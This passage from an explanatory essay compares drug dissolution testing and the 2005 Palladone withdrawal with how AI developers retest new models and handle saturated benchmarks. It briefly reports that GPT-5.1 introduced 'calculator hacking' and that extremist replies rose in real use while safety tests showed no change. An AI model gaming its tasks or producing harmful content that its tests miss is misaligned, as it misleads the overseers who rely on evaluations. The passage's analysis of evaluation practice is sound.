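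The strongest drink was an extreme test, equivalent to drinking a third of a bottle of spirits in about five minutes. A second study found no effect when people drank alcohol three hours before taking the capsule or four hours after. But an opioid overdose can stop breathing, and FDA's *Palladone Extended Release Capsules (hydromorphone)* (2005) warned that these drug levels might kill even patients who were used to opioids.

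FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Palladone (hydromorphone hydrochloride, extended release capsules)* announced in July 2005 that Purdue had agreed to stop selling the drug at the agency's request. The FDA knew of no patient who had suffered a life-threatening reaction. BioCentury's *Purdue withdraws Palladone* (2005) reported that doctors had prescribed the drug to 11,500 people and that its label already warned patients to avoid alcohol. The FDA evidently didn't think a warning was enough when ignoring it once could be fatal.

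The bench test correctly predicted the danger once the laboratory used a liquid containing alcohol. Routine quality tests for similar opioid products used liquids without alcohol, and the FDA's 1997 guidance discourages mixtures of alcohol and water when companies build a correlation. This makes sense for predicting ordinary use, but an accurate correlation could then fail to show what happens when a patient drinks alcohol.

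The withdrawn capsule contained a lot of release-controlling material that dissolves in strong alcohol but not in water. But Walden and colleagues, some of whom worked for a company associated with Purdue, found no clear relationship between products' ingredients and their risk with alcohol. When they tested nine other opioid products in up to 40% alcohol, only one clearly released its drug faster at first, and they estimated that the drug's peak level in people would rise by 15% to 30%. They proposed testing every slow-release product in alcohol during development.

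Regulators now ask for dissolution tests in alcohol. The FDA's *Bioavailability Studies Submitted in NDAs or INDs* has an appendix on how to run them. Slides from the FDA recommend testing 12 units of the highest and lowest strengths in acid with 0%, 5%, 20% and 40% alcohol, and recording the whole dissolution curve each time.

An AI developer could do something similar by testing foreseeable conditions even when its terms of use forbid or discourage them. It might test very long conversations, or instructions from a business customer that conflict with the developer's. The list would be harder to complete, because nobody knows the full range of conditions in which a general AI model will be used. A laboratory can cover nearly the whole range of alcohol strengths with a few tests, since few drinks are stronger than 40% alcohol.

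### New batch, new formulation or new mechanism

How much of the old evidence applies to a new model depends on the kind of change. In the mildest case, a developer runs the same model on more computers, which is like making another batch of a drug or moving its production to a new site. A fixed set of tests should be enough to check that the model's answers haven't changed, and earlier evidence about its behaviour should still apply. The difference between OpenAI's simulation and its live service is a reason to run those tests on the live service.

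Training a model further while its tools and uses stay the same is closer to changing a drug's formulation. In that case, a calibrated benchmark or a deployment simulation could replace a new trial if it had already predicted changes of similar size. The developer would also have to compare the forecast with real use afterwards.

The FDA doesn't recommend using an existing correlation for a product with a new release mechanism. The equivalent for AI might be a model that acts on its own for hours when its predecessor only answered questions, or one that can use tools its predecessor lacked. Earlier forecasts, even accurate ones, would then be weak evidence about the new model. The developer would need new trials, or a limited release in which it could watch the model closely and withdraw it if necessary.

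It is hard to tell which case applies. Pharmaceutical scientists can investigate a tablet's mechanism directly, for instance by measuring whether the drug leaves with the polymer or without it. An AI developer knows what it changed in training but often doesn't know what effect the change had. Version numbers are a poor guide, since GPT-5.1 sounds like a minor revision of GPT-5 but introduced calculator hacking.

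Developers could reasonably treat every newly trained model as at least a new formulation, and assume a new mechanism whenever its abilities, tools or independence go beyond what earlier trials covered. Retesting on this basis would be expensive for companies that release a model every month or two, and many of the retests would reveal no problems. But a developer that assumes a smaller change may discover its mistake only after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

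### When a benchmark runs out of room

Retesting is informative only if the test can still detect a difference. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. Akhtar and colleagues, whom Zhu cites, found in 2026 that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be. A dissolution test would also fail to distinguish versions of a product if the analyst took the first sample after they had all fully dissolved.

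Small differences near the top of the scale can matter to users. Suppose one model scores 96% on 500 questions and another scores 97.4%. The second model fails 35% less often, which might be important to a hospital. But chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, and a few errors in the benchmark's answer key would make the comparison even less reliable.

Safety tests can also stop showing differences between models once every model passes. Every GPT-5 model that Williams and colleagues studied passed OpenAI's difficult prompts about extremism, so that test showed no change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. In real conversations, however, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. The lower figure is probably based on only one or two cases, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

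Evaluators could preserve some of a benchmark's link to earlier trials by building its replacement early and running both on the same models while the old benchmark still separates them. If a benchmark saturates before its calibration study is finished, evaluators will have learned to interpret scores that no longer distinguish the models they need to assess.
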